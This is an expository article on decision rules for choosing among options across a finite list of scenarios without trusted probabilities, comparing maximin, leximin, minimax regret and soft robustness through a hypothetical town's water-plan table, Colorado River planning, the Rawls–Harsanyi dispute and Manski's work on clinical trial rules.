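# Max-min, min-max regret and soft robustness as rules for choosing across a finite set of scenarios

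## The problem: known scenarios, unknown probabilities

Maximin, minimax regret and soft robustness are rules from decision theory for choosing one option when the results depend on facts that nobody yet knows. They suit cases where the chooser can list the possible scenarios and say how well each option would do in each one, but has no trustworthy probabilities for them. Water agencies, central banks and climate planners all face such choices. The rules can disagree even on small, ordinary examples because they rest on different views of what a cautious choice should protect.

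### Options, scenarios and payoffs

An *option* is an action the chooser can take, and the *menu* is the set of options available in a given choice. A *scenario* is a complete description of how the world might be, drawn from a finite list. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an option's result is in a scenario, with higher numbers for better results. The payoff of option a in scenario s is written u(a, s). These payoffs form a table with one row for each option and one column for each scenario. The chooser picks a row without knowing which column is the true scenario.

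A hypothetical town must choose one of four water plans. Its engineers have narrowed the future of the local river to three scenarios.

| Plan | Scenario 1: river shrinks severely | Scenario 2: river shrinks moderately | Scenario 3: river holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: recycling plant | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B: small reservoir | 20 | 55 | 84 |
| C: leak repair and farm water | 32 | 84 | 40 |
| D: large reservoir | 0 | 36 | 126 |

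Plan A is to build a plant that cleans and reuses waste water. It does not depend on the river, so it scores 40 points in every scenario. Plan D is to build a large reservoir, which does very well if the river holds up but is worth nothing if the river shrinks severely, because it would be mostly empty. Plan B is to build a smaller reservoir. Plan C is to repair leaking pipes and buy water from nearby farms. It does best when the river shrinks moderately, because the farms have little to sell if the river shrinks severely, and the town hardly needs the extra water if the river is full.

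Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, set up the classical problem in the same way, with a choice set, a "state space" and a function giving the welfare of each action in each state. They note that the classical theory assumes the true state is in the state space, which leaves unlisted scenarios as a separate problem.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

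If the town trusted some set of probabilities, it could choose the plan with the highest *expected value*, the average payoff weighted by the probabilities of the scenarios. But which plan that is depends heavily on the probabilities. Plan A has the highest expected value if scenarios 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Plan C has the highest at 60, 20 and 20 per cent, plan B at 45, 25 and 30 per cent, and plan D if all three scenarios are equally likely. The town therefore can't use expected value to choose a plan if it can't choose among these sets of probabilities.

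Decision theorists speak of *risk* when the probabilities are known. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) traces the contrast between risk and uncertainty to the economist Frank Knight in 1921, and describes Luce and Raiffa's 1957 version as the best known. In that version, each action leads to one known outcome under certainty, and to one of several outcomes with known probabilities under risk. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown or do not even make sense.

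*Deep uncertainty* is a newer term, from operations research and engineering. The encyclopedia definition that Mogensen and Thorstad quote covers two situations. In the first, people can list several plausible possibilities but cannot rank them by likelihood. In the second, which is worse, they know only that they do not know. Maximin and its rivals need the first situation, because without a list there is no table to apply them to. Other fields have their own names for much the same thing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) mentions ambiguity in decision theory, Knightian uncertainty in macroeconomics and model uncertainty in several disciplines.

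The Bureau of Reclamation faces this problem on the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland. The operating rules for the river's two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026, and the Bureau had to propose new ones. The biggest unknown is how much water the river will carry. The Bureau has spent heavily on better predictions since 2004, with only limited improvement, and its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) concludes that nobody can confidently assign probabilities to particular futures.

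Experts do have models of the river's future, and the trouble is that they have several. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes five sets of projected flows, each with its own assumption:

- the coming decades resemble the years from 1988 to 2023, which were about 11% drier than the full record since 1906;
- the river follows the temperature and rainfall in a set of global climate projections;
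- the present drying trend continues, with wider swings between wet and dry years;
- a drought like that of 1576–1600 returns;
- flows come from an older generation of climate projections, but wet and dry years follow one another as they did in the distant past.

The agency assembled 400 sequences of yearly flows from these. Their long-run averages range from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is the water that covers one acre to a depth of one foot). The historical average is 14.6 million since 1906 and 12.4 million since 2000.

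The fraction of sequences in which a plan fails, say 100 of the 400, is not its probability of failure, because the agency did not choose the sequences to match any estimate of likelihood. For half of them, it used an algorithm that selects sequences as different as possible from the existing ones, to fill gaps in the range. The Bureau of Reclamation's 2026 *DMDU Overview and Approach* (DMDU stands for "decision making under deep uncertainty") adds that such percentages can vary widely with the set of flows used to calculate them, and that scientists have no consensus on how likely any given scenario is.

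The outcomes in the table are much better known than the probabilities. The agency's models can calculate the result of each option under each sequence of flows, and some of the findings don't depend on the odds. One option would tie the yearly release from Lake Powell to the river's average flow over three years. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, a ten-year drought with an average flow below 11.9 million acre-feet a year would then be likely to bring the lake below 3,500 feet, which is ten feet above the level at which its dam stops producing power. The river averaged 11.8 million from 2012 to 2021.

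The agency ranked its options by the share of futures in which each met a fixed target. This is a "good enough" standard, not one of the three rules. On 21 August 2026, the Interior Department (2026) announced the resulting ten-year framework, which includes operating guidelines for 2027 and 2028 only.

### What the numbers must mean

Decision rules differ in how much precision they need from a payoff table. Maximin uses only the order of the payoffs, but those payoffs must be comparable across scenarios. The town must be able to say that 40 points in a severe drought is a better result than 36 points in a moderate one. The size of the gap does not matter. Maximin would choose the same plan if the largest figure in the table, plan D's 126, were 120 or 200.

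Minimax regret and averaging need more than the order of the payoffs, because they subtract and add. A gap of 20 points has to mean the same amount of good in every column and at every point on the scale. Raising the 126 to 200 switches the minimax regret choice from plan B to plan D, although the order of all twelve payoffs stays the same. Lowering it to 120 changes the plan with the best plain average from D to B. If the payoffs are only grades (poor, fair, good), maximin can be used but regrets can't be meaningfully computed.

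In one respect, though, regret and averages are less demanding than maximin. Suppose the engineers add 100 points to every plan's score in scenario 1, perhaps because they now measure benefits there from a lower starting point. The differences between plans within that scenario stay the same, so minimax regret and the plain average choose as they did before, but maximin switches from plan A to plan B. A study that reports each option's improvement over doing nothing in each scenario may therefore be fine for regret but quite misleading for comparing worst cases, if doing nothing is much worse in some scenarios than in others.

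Cordone notes in *Decision-making under ignorance*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Milan, that the standard rules keep their rankings if every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same constant added to it. Each of these rules therefore works equally well with payoffs in points, dollars or thousands of dollars, provided that equal steps on the scale are equally good. If running out of water is far worse for the town than a score of 0 suggests, the town should correct that score before applying any rule.

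### Dominance

Some choices need no rule of this kind. One option *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Plan C would dominate a fifth plan that paid 30, 50 and 36, so the town could reject that plan without knowing any probabilities. Dominitz and Manski call respect for dominance the one essentially universally accepted principle in the classical theory. Their version requires only that a rule never score the dominated option higher, so the two may score equally.

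Dominance removes none of the town's four plans. A is the best in scenario 1, C in scenario 2 and D in scenario 3, so no other plan can dominate any of those. B is never the best, but it beats A in scenario 2, D in scenario 1 and C in scenario 3, so none of them dominates it. The closest case is C against A, where C is 44 points better in scenario 2, equal in scenario 3 and only 8 points worse in scenario 1. Many people would find that choice easy, but they would be judging that 44 points in one scenario outweigh 8 in another, and dominance gives no basis for that judgement.

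The hard choice is therefore always among undominated options. Switching between two that have different outcomes means doing better in one scenario and worse in another. The chooser could use trusted probabilities to weigh the gain against the loss, but without them needs some other rule for deciding how much each scenario counts.

### Three rules and four answers

*Maximin* (or max-min) chooses the option whose lowest payoff across the scenarios is highest. *Minimax regret* (or min-max regret) chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a scenario is the best payoff that any available option gives in that scenario, minus the option's own payoff. *Soft robustness* is a family of rules that protect against bad scenarios less strictly than maximin, by averaging, weighting or relaxing the guarantee.

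A simple member of that family, the *mean-worst mix*, scores each option as λ times its equal-weight average payoff plus (1 − λ) times its lowest payoff, with λ between 0 and 1. It reduces to maximin at λ = 0 and to the equal-weight average at λ = 1.

On the town's table, maximin picks plan A, minimax regret picks plan B, the mean-worst mix with λ = 1/2 picks plan C, and the equal-weight average picks plan D. All four rules respect dominance and use the same twelve numbers, yet between them they pick every plan in the table. Cordone gives another example, with four options and four scenarios, in which the worst-case rule, the regret rule and the equal-weight average each choose a different option.

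### Where the rules came from

The oldest of these ideas is the equal-weight average, which is named after Pierre-Simon Laplace. The others took shape around 1950. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, proposed judging an option by its worst case. The statistician Leonard Savage objected and proposed comparing an option with its alternatives in each scenario, which gives the measure called regret. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a weighted average of an option's worst and best payoffs, with the weight reflecting how pessimistic the chooser is.

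Once several rules had been proposed, people began to ask how to choose between them. In *Games Against Nature*, a RAND Corporation research memorandum, Milnor (1951) studied the rules through axioms, formal conditions that a sensible rule might have to meet. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz had already characterised a rule this way in notes for the Cowles Commission, an economic research body, and credited the axioms to a discussion paper by Herman Chernoff.

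Some researchers don't think axioms are the right test of a decision rule. Dominitz and Manski distinguish the normative study of decisions, which values consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake, from prescriptive study, which asks whether a rule helps people decide better in practice. They describe their own work as prescriptive.

Later work mostly applied these rules. In operations research, the worst-case and regret rules became standard objectives in robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that perform acceptably across a whole set of possible data. In macroeconomics, Hansen and Sargent applied a worst-case rule to monetary policy in 2001, using a large set of models around one central model as the scenarios.

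Econometricians came to the rules through *partial identification*, the study of cases in which the data and believable assumptions narrow an unknown quantity to a range rather than a single value. Manski recommends minimax regret for such cases and has applied it with two colleagues to climate policy, where several dozen groups run rival models and nobody has established which is best.

Planners came to this problem through computer simulation. Around the turn of the millennium, researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making, a method that tests candidate policies against many possible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application from 2000, in which Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions, and scored each policy by its regret. The Bureau of Reclamation began using RAND's methods in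 its long-term planning for the Colorado River in 2012.

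## Maximin: judge each option by its worst scenario

In symbols, maximin chooses the option a that achieves

max over a of [ min over s of u(a, s) ]

The inner minimum is the smallest number in an option's row of the payoff table, and the outer maximum is the largest of these minimums. In the town's table, the lowest payoffs are 40 for plan A, 20 for plan B, 32 for plan C and 0 for plan D, so maximin ranks the plans A, C, B, D.

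Decision theorists call an option's lowest payoff its *security level*. In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich connects this term with the modern idea of robustness, where an option with a higher security level is more robust. Plan A has a security level of 40, so the town will get at least 40 in every scenario on the list. No other plan guarantees more than 32.

The worst scenario can differ from one option to another. Plans B, C and D all do worst in scenario 1, but Sniedovich gives an example with five scenarios in which the options do worst in different ones. The first option has payoffs of 5, 4, 4, 6 and 9, the second 8, 9, 7, 1 and 2, and the third 8, 8, 3, 7 and 5. Their lowest payoffs are 4, 1 and 3, so maximin chooses the first. A planner who picked one "worst-case scenario" in advance and prepared only for that would be using a different rule. Preparing for scenario 4, for example,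 would lead to the third option, which has the highest payoff there, 7.

When the numbers are costs, the rule becomes min-max, which selects the option whose highest cost is lowest. Sniedovich illustrates this with a choice among five levels of protection against natural disasters for a large public facility. Each cost, in millions of dollars, is the price of the protection plus the damage that still occurs.

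| Level of protection | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| High | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| Very high | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Min-max chooses very high protection, which costs 6 million more than high protection in four scenarios and 1 million less in the fifth. Sniedovich suggests thinking of the extra cost as an insurance premium against the worst case. The 44 points the town gives up in scenario 2 by choosing plan A over plan C are a similar premium.

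### A game against Nature

People often picture Wald's rule as a game between the chooser and an opponent called Nature. In Sniedovich's account, the chooser moves first, and Nature responds with the worst scenario for the chosen option. If the town builds the large reservoir, Nature responds with a severe drought and the town gets 0. If the town builds the recycling plant, it gets at least 40 whatever Nature does. A chooser who expects to play this game should pick the option with the highest security level.

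The town can prepare for the worst without predicting that it will happen or believing that the river is hostile. Nature in this picture stands for the chooser's uncertainty, and the river's flow does not depend on what the town builds. The philosopher John Rawls made a similar point about people who must choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. He thought they might choose as if an enemy were going to assign them that place, but should not believe the enemy exists, because they should not reason from false premises.

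Maximin also assumes that the true scenario is on the list, that the chooser must act before finding out which one it is, and that nothing can be known about which scenarios are more likely. The last assumption is strong, because it means that even a rough belief that severe droughts are rare cannot be used in the calculation.

Because the players move in order, this game is simpler than most games of conflict, in which the players choose without seeing each other's moves. Theorists analyse those games by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player would want to change. Maximin does not require one. In another of Sniedovich's tables, one option yields 2 and 3 in two scenarios and the other yields 4 and 1. Maximin chooses the first option because it guarantees 2 (choosing by lottery could raise the guarantee to 2.5). The result is not an equilibrium, because a chooser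 who learned that the first scenario was true would want to switch to the other option and get 4.

### Ties and leximin

Maximin ranks options equally if they have the same lowest payoff, even when one dominates the other. Suppose the engineers propose an improved recycling plant, plan E, that pays 40, 60 and 60. Plan E dominates plan A, but maximin is indifferent between them because both have a lowest payoff of 40.

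*Leximin*, short for lexicographic maximin, breaks such ties. It arranges each option's payoffs from lowest to highest and compares the lowest ones. If those are equal, it compares the second-lowest, and so on until the payoffs differ. Plan E beats plan A at the second step, by 60 to 40. The town's original four plans have no ties, so leximin chooses plan A from them, as maximin does.

Maximin can select a dominated option from a finite table only through ties of this kind. If an option is worse than another in every scenario, its lowest payoff is also lower, so maximin rejects it. Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) show in *Characterizing cautious choice* that maximin may not reject such an option when there are infinitely many scenarios.

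Leximin can also distinguish between options when one scenario is equally bad for all of them. If all four plans scored 0 in some fourth scenario, maximin would rank them equally, but leximin would compare the other payoffs and choose plan A. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, used this feature to characterise leximin. He required a rule to disregard any scenario in which all options do equally well. He also required it to respect dominance strictly, rank options consistently as the menu changes, disregard the labels of the scenarios and use only the order of the payoffs. Given enough distinct levels of outcome, only leximin and its mirror image, which compares the best payoffs first, can meet these conditions. Adding a mild pessimism condition leaves only leximin.

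A drawback of leximin is that its choice can depend on how finely the planner divides the scenarios. Suppose option X has payoffs of 0 and 10 in two scenarios, and option Y has payoffs of 5 and 0. Both have a lowest payoff of 0, so leximin compares the other payoffs and chooses X. Now the planner splits the first scenario into two versions with identical payoffs, perhaps a drought that starts in spring and one that starts in autumn. X now has payoffs of 0, 0 and 10, while Y has 5, 5 and 0, so leximin switches to Y. Maximin ranks the options equally in both cases. Mosquera and colleagues also note that leximin fails a condition of continuity. For instance, if Y's lowest payoff in the two-scenario case rose from 0 to 0.001, leximin would choose Y however large X's other payoff was.

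### The case for maximin

Maximin's main attraction is that its guarantee does not depend on any estimate of likelihood. If the list of scenarios is complete and the payoffs are right, plan A gives the town at least 40 points even if every forecaster is wrong about the odds. Wald called maximin solutions reasonable in general when the experimenter has no probability distribution to start from, in a passage from his 1950 book quoted in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986).

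A guarantee may also be easier to defend to other people. Residents who disagree about the chance of a severe drought can still check that plan A gives 40 in each scenario. Mosquera and colleagues describe maximin as "cautious choice", which aims to avoid disastrous outcomes rather than find the best one. The rule's missed opportunities will not trouble someone with that aim.

The rule is most convincing when there is a real adversary. Say a company must decide how to guard its three sites, and a saboteur will see where the guards are before choosing a target. The saboteur will pick whatever hurts the company most, so assuming the worst is an accurate prediction. Maximin is also central to the theory of games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Mosquera and colleagues cite John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which shows that every such game with finitely many moves has a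 definite value if the players can randomise. The argument is weaker for opponents with other aims, such as a thief who wants the most valuable goods even if losing something else would harm the owner more.

Ruin is a separate reason for caution. A town can make up for one bad year in later good years, but a loss such as death or the extinction of a species is permanent. Sniedovich shows how to build this into the rule by giving a payoff of minus infinity to any result that breaks an essential requirement. Maximin then rejects every option that would break the requirement in even one scenario, as long as some other option meets it in every scenario.

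The severity of a loss does not by itself justify ignoring its probability, though, because an expected value calculation also includes severity, as a large negative payoff. The argument from ruin supports maximin only if the chooser also has no good estimate of how likely ruin is.

### Rawls's three conditions

In his 1971 theory of justice, Rawls said that maximin was not a suitable guide to choices under uncertainty in general. He thought it was reasonable in special situations, which he described with three conditions that he took from the economist William Fellner:

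- The chooser has strong reasons to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to results that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls illustrated the rule with a choice among three gambles. The first could lose $700 or gain $800 or $1,200. The second could lose $800 or gain $700 or $1,400. The third could gain $500, $600 or $800. Maximin selects the third because its worst outcome is a gain of $500, while the other two could lose money. A person who needs $500 and cannot afford to lose $700 has good reason to choose the third gamble, especially if they don't know the odds.

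Rawls used the conditions in a thought experiment called the original position, in which people choose the basic principles of their society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, these people know general facts about subjects such as psychology and economics, but nothing about their own characteristics or historical circumstances. Rawls argued that they have no basis for estimating probabilities, that his principles of justice would secure them a satisfactory minimum, and that other principles might allow something as bad as serfdom. One principle he thought they would choose is the *difference principle*, which judges inequalities by how they affect the worst-off members of society.

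The town's choice meets only one of Rawls's conditions, the lack of trustworthy probabilities. The town values 84 points much more than 40 in its payoff table, so it cares about gains above the guaranteed minimum. If plan A's lowest payoff of 40 is satisfactory, plan C's lowest payoff of 32 is not clearly intolerable. Rawls's argument therefore gives the town little reason to prefer A to C.

### Using a set of probabilities

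Many people know something about the probabilities, but not enough to give each scenario a single one. Gilboa and Schmeidler developed a version of maximin for them. They started from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, with two urns of 100 balls each. One urn has 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other has red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person can win $100 by betting correctly on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns.

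Experimenters have found that people do not mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the urn with known contents. No single set of probabilities explains both preferences. If red and black are equally good bets in the urn with unknown contents, each must have a probability of one half, which should make the two urns equally attractive.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people consider a whole set of probability distributions. They judge each bet by its lowest expected payoff over that set. Suppose a person thinks that the unknown urn could hold anything from 40 to 60 black balls. If payoffs are in dollars, a bet on either colour has a lowest expected payoff of $40, compared with $50 for the known urn. The general rule, *maxmin expected utility*, chooses the option a that achieves

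max over a of [ min over p in C of Σ p(s) u(a, s) ]

Here C is the set of distributions, p(s) is the probability that distribution p gives to scenario s, and the sum runs over all scenarios.

Plain maximin is the case in which C contains every probability distribution over the scenarios. An option's expected payoff is a weighted average of its payoffs, so it is never below the lowest one. It equals the lowest under the distribution that puts all the probability on the option's worst scenario, and C includes that distribution. If C contains only one distribution, the rule is to maximize expected payoff under it.

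Even loose bounds on the scenarios' probabilities can change the choice. Suppose the town's engineers agree only that a severe drought has a probability of at most 60 per cent and a moderate one at least 20 per cent. The lowest expected payoffs are then 40 for plan A, 34 for plan B, 44 for plan C and 14.4 for plan D, so the town would choose plan C.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which preferences fit their rule. Apart from common assumptions such as transitivity and continuity, they need two conditions:

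- *Uncertainty aversion* requires that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Tossing a coin between red and black in the unknown urn, for example, gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.
- *Certainty independence* requires that a preference between two options stay the same if the chooser mixes both, in equal proportions, with an option that pays the same in every scenario.

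Anyone whose preferences meet all these assumptions chooses as if ranking options by their lowest expected payoff over some set of distributions. The theorem does not determine how large this set is, so the chooser has to decide which distributions are credible. A chooser with no information at all uses plain maximin.

### Harsanyi's objection

From the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, most decision theorists favoured maximin or a relative of it. The economist John Harsanyi thought they had been right to give it up and that Rawls was wrong to revive it. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he imagined a person in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but it starts the next day, so taking it means flying there, with a very small risk of dying in a crash.

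The worst result of the New York offer is a poor job, and that of the Chicago offer is death. Maximin therefore requires the person to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi added that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. He thought it extremely irrational to base a choice entirely on a very unlikely event.

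Harsanyi also argued that people who use maximin can't avoid probabilities, because they act as if the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one. This is too strong for the town's table, where Plan A has the highest expected value only if scenario 1 has a probability of at least about 64 per cent, which is pessimistic but far from certain. In Sniedovich's example, with payoffs of 2 and 3 against 4 and 1, the maximin choice has at least as high an expected value as the alternative if the second scenario is at least as likely as the first. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that maximin can commit people to acting on a pessimistic view of the odds that they have no reason to hold.

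A defender of maximin could reply that the job example is unfair, because Wald's rule is for people who know nothing about how likely each scenario is, and travellers know that crashes are rare. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can use that knowledge. Suppose that the New York job is worth 40 points, the Chicago job 100 and death −1,000,000, and that the traveller is sure only that the chance of a crash is at most one in a million. The Chicago job's lowest expected payoff is then about 99, so the traveller should accept it. This reply defends caution well, but it leaves plain maximin with a much smaller role, because people can usually rule out some probabilities.

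### Does Rawls's reply save the rule?

Harsanyi also criticised the difference principle. In one of his examples, a doctor has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months of life. The difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the drug would do the other patient far more good.

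Rawls (1974) replied in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not apply to small-scale questions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi quotes this reply in a postscript and objects that the same question arises when a country divides its medical staff among hundreds of thousands of patients. He saw no reason why moral principles should change once a certain number of people are involved.

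Even if this reply succeeds for justice, it does not defend maximin as a rule for decisions. Rawls called the principle of equity and the rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and said that his reasons for the principle did not depend on the rule. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about the original position because they hold different moral ideals, not because of a technical mistake about decision theory. If so, accepting or rejecting the difference principle would not settle whether the town should build plan A.

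Any defence of the decision rule has to rest on the three conditions. They exclude the job example, since the traveller knows that a crash is unlikely and cares a great deal about having a better job. Harsanyi replied that maximin is sometimes reasonable, but only when its choice has the highest expected value, or close to it.

A modified version of the town's problem supports him. Suppose the taps run dry at any score below 35, an outcome the town values at −1,000, and no score above 40 is worth more than 5 extra points. The conditions about gains and unacceptable results now hold, and plan A is clearly the right choice. But plans B, C and D are each worth −1,000 in scenario 1 and at most 45 in the others, so none of them can beat plan A on expected value unless scenario 1 has a probability below about half a per cent. The town doesn't need probabilities here because almost any would lead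 to the same choice.

Maximin is still useful in such a case because the town doesn't have to agree on the odds. Rawls's conditions therefore justify maximin where they hold, but not as a general rule, and Rawls did not claim otherwise. Relying on these conditions also removes maximin's advantage of needing only the order of the payoffs, because the town must know how much gains above the minimum matter to tell whether the conditions hold.

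Rawls had also argued that a cautious choice is easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi thought it was harder, because under the difference principle everyone except the worst-off could complain that their ancestors had given too much weight to a position that few people occupy. Similarly, if the town builds plan A and the river then shrinks only moderately, residents might ask why it gave up 44 points to avoid a possible loss of 8.

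### Payoffs above the minimum

Maximin ignores everything above an option's lowest payoff. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give an example in which one option pays 0 and 20 in two scenarios and the other pays 1 and 10. Maximin chooses the second option, which is 1 point better in the first scenario and 10 points worse in the second. It would make the same choice even if the 20 were 20 million. Leximin also chooses the second option, because it looks past the lowest payoffs only when they are tied.

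Rawls discussed a more extreme version. For any whole number n, one option scores 0 in the first scenario and n in the second, while the other scores 1/n and 1. When n is 1,000, maximin selects the second option, giving up 999 points in one scenario to gain a thousandth of a point in the other. Rawls agreed that following the rule becomes irrational at some point as n grows, but he argued that such trade-offs do not arise in the choice of a society's basic institutions, partly because improving the prospects of the better-off tends to help the worst-off too. Because this argument depends on how societies work, a water planner or an investor would need a separate one to show that their own options are similarly limited.

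The problem is most serious when one scenario is worse than the others whatever the chooser does. Puppe and Schlag mention a firm that would earn less in a recession than in a boom under any strategy. Maximin would rank the firm's strategies by their results in the recession alone. Puppe and Schlag also show that Milnor's axioms, which are usually used to support maximin, would in such cases equally allow the firm to ignore the recession and compare only its results in the boom.

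Something close to this happens in the town's table. Every plan has its lowest payoff in scenario 1, though plan A's is tied, so maximin ranks the four plans by their scenario 1 payoffs. Plan C's 84 points in a moderate drought and plan D's 126 if the river holds up have no effect on the choice.

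## Minimax regret: stay close to the best that was possible

Minimax regret compares each payoff with the best one that any option gives in the same scenario, so all three columns of the town's table can affect the choice. If u*(s) is the best payoff in scenario s, the regret of option a in that scenario is u*(s) − u(a, s). The rule chooses the option a that achieves

min over a of [ max over s of ( u*(s) − u(a, s) ) ]

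To apply this rule, the town first finds the highest payoff in each column of its table: 40 in scenario 1 (plan A), 84 in scenario 2 (plan C) and 126 in scenario 3 (plan D). It then subtracts each payoff from the highest one in the same column to get a table of regrets. Finally, it finds the largest regret in each row and picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Largest regret |
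|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recycling plant | 0 | 44 | 86 | 86 |
| B: small reservoir | 20 | 29 | 42 | 42 |
| C: leak repair and farm water | 8 | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| D: large reservoir | 40 | 48 | 0 | 48 |

The rule chooses plan B, although B is not the best in any scenario. Each other plan is best in one scenario but falls further behind in another than B ever does. Plan D comes second, and plans A and C, which maximin ranks first and second, tie for last.

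An option's largest regret can occur in the scenario where its payoff is highest. Plan B has its highest payoff, 84, if the river holds up, but that is also where it falls furthest behind the best plan. In the game against Nature, Nature would now choose the scenario that maximizes the town's regret. If the town built the recycling plant, Nature would choose a full river instead of a drought.

When the numbers are costs, regret is an option's cost minus the lowest cost in the same scenario. In Sniedovich's example of protection against natural disasters, the lowest costs in the five scenarios are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 million dollars. Very high protection, the min-max choice, has a maximum regret of 12 million, because in the first scenario it costs 12 million and having no protection costs 0. Low and medium protection tie for the smallest maximum regret, at 3 million.

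### Regret as a distance

Regret here is a distance, not an emotion. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* describes it as a measure of how near an action comes to being optimal. The town can calculate it before building anything, and the number doesn't depend on whether anyone later finds out how the other plans would have performed. People who expect to feel bad about a wrong choice can include that feeling in the payoffs, but the rule doesn't require it.

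Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. Like Wald's maximin rule, it judges an option by its worst case, but it measures how bad a scenario is by how much better the best option would have done, rather than by how low the payoff is. Harm that no option can avoid therefore has no effect on the choice.

Minimax regret solves the problem of the firm that earns less in a recession whatever it does. Suppose one strategy earns 10 in a recession and 90 in a boom, while another earns 12 and 60. Maximin chooses the second because 12 is more than 10. Minimax regret chooses the first because its largest regret is 2, in a recession, while the second's is 30, in a boom.

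### The case for a small maximum regret

Manski argues that people who cannot find the best option can still look for one that is never far from the best. Minimax regret does this by minimising what he calls "the maximum distance from optimality" across everything the chooser does not know. Plan B is within 42 points of the best plan in every scenario, while every other plan in the table falls more than 42 points short in at least one.

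The guarantee also holds for expected values. Whatever probabilities the scenarios have, an option's expected payoff is below the highest expected payoff by at most the option's largest regret. The gap in expected payoff is a weighted average of the gaps in the separate scenarios, and none of those is larger than the option's regret in that scenario. With probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, for example, plan A has the highest expected payoff and plan B is 10.1 points behind. With 60, 20 and 20 per cent, plan C is highest and plan B is 4.2 points behind. If all three scenarios are equally likely, plan D is highest and plan B is only 1 point behind. Residents who hold these different views could all accept plan B with a modest loss in expected payoff by their own estimates.

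The rule finds the option with the smallest maximum regret, but that regret can still be large, and the larger it is, the less reassurance the rule gives. A shortfall of 42 points is a third of the best payoff in scenario 3, and in a severe drought plan B gives only half as much as plan A.

### Choosing between medical treatments

Manski has used the rule to criticise the way medical researchers choose treatments. They usually run a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or the standard one. The new treatment could do better through luck alone, so they apply a significance test. By convention, the test allows at most a 5 per cent chance of recommending a new treatment that is no better. Researchers typically recruit enough patients to keep the chance of missing an important improvement between 10 and 20 per cent.

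In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) repeats three objections to hypothesis testing that he and Aleksey Tetenov made in 2016. The theory gives no reason to tolerate one type of error so much more readily than the other, ignores how much patients lose from an error, and does not extend easily to choices among several treatments. The objections concern the use of trials to decide how to treat patients, not their use to advance medical science.

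Regret addresses the first two objections because it is the chance of a wrong choice multiplied by the loss that choice would cause. The scenarios here are the possible true effects of the two treatments, and the options are rules for choosing a treatment based on the trial results.

In a trial with about 310 patients on each treatment, where around half recover, the measured difference in recovery rates has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 4 percentage points. If doctors follow the 5 per cent test, their largest regret is about 3.3 percentage points. It occurs when the new treatment truly raises the recovery rate by almost 6 points, because they would still keep the old treatment more than half the time. Their regret from adopting a worse treatment is never more than about 0.03 points.

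Doctors who choose the treatment with the higher average in the trial have a maximum regret of about 0.7 points, a fifth as much. When chance errors follow a bell curve, as they nearly do in a trial of this size, no other rule has a smaller maximum regret. A rule that favours either treatment reduces the regret from one mistake but increases it by more for the other. In smaller or less regular trials, choosing the higher average often still approximates minimax regret well.

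Doctors may have good reasons to be more careful with new treatments, such as side effects that a short trial would miss. A regret calculation can account for these reasons by giving the new treatment a lower payoff, which others can then dispute. The 5 per cent convention uses the same threshold for every treatment, from skin creams to chemotherapy.

Maximin is of little use for this problem. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2023) explains that if both treatments might give every patient the worst possible outcome, all rules have the same worst case. Maximin then ranks a rule that ignores the trial as highly as one that uses it. Every rule has zero regret in that scenario, so the choice under minimax regret depends on the other scenarios.

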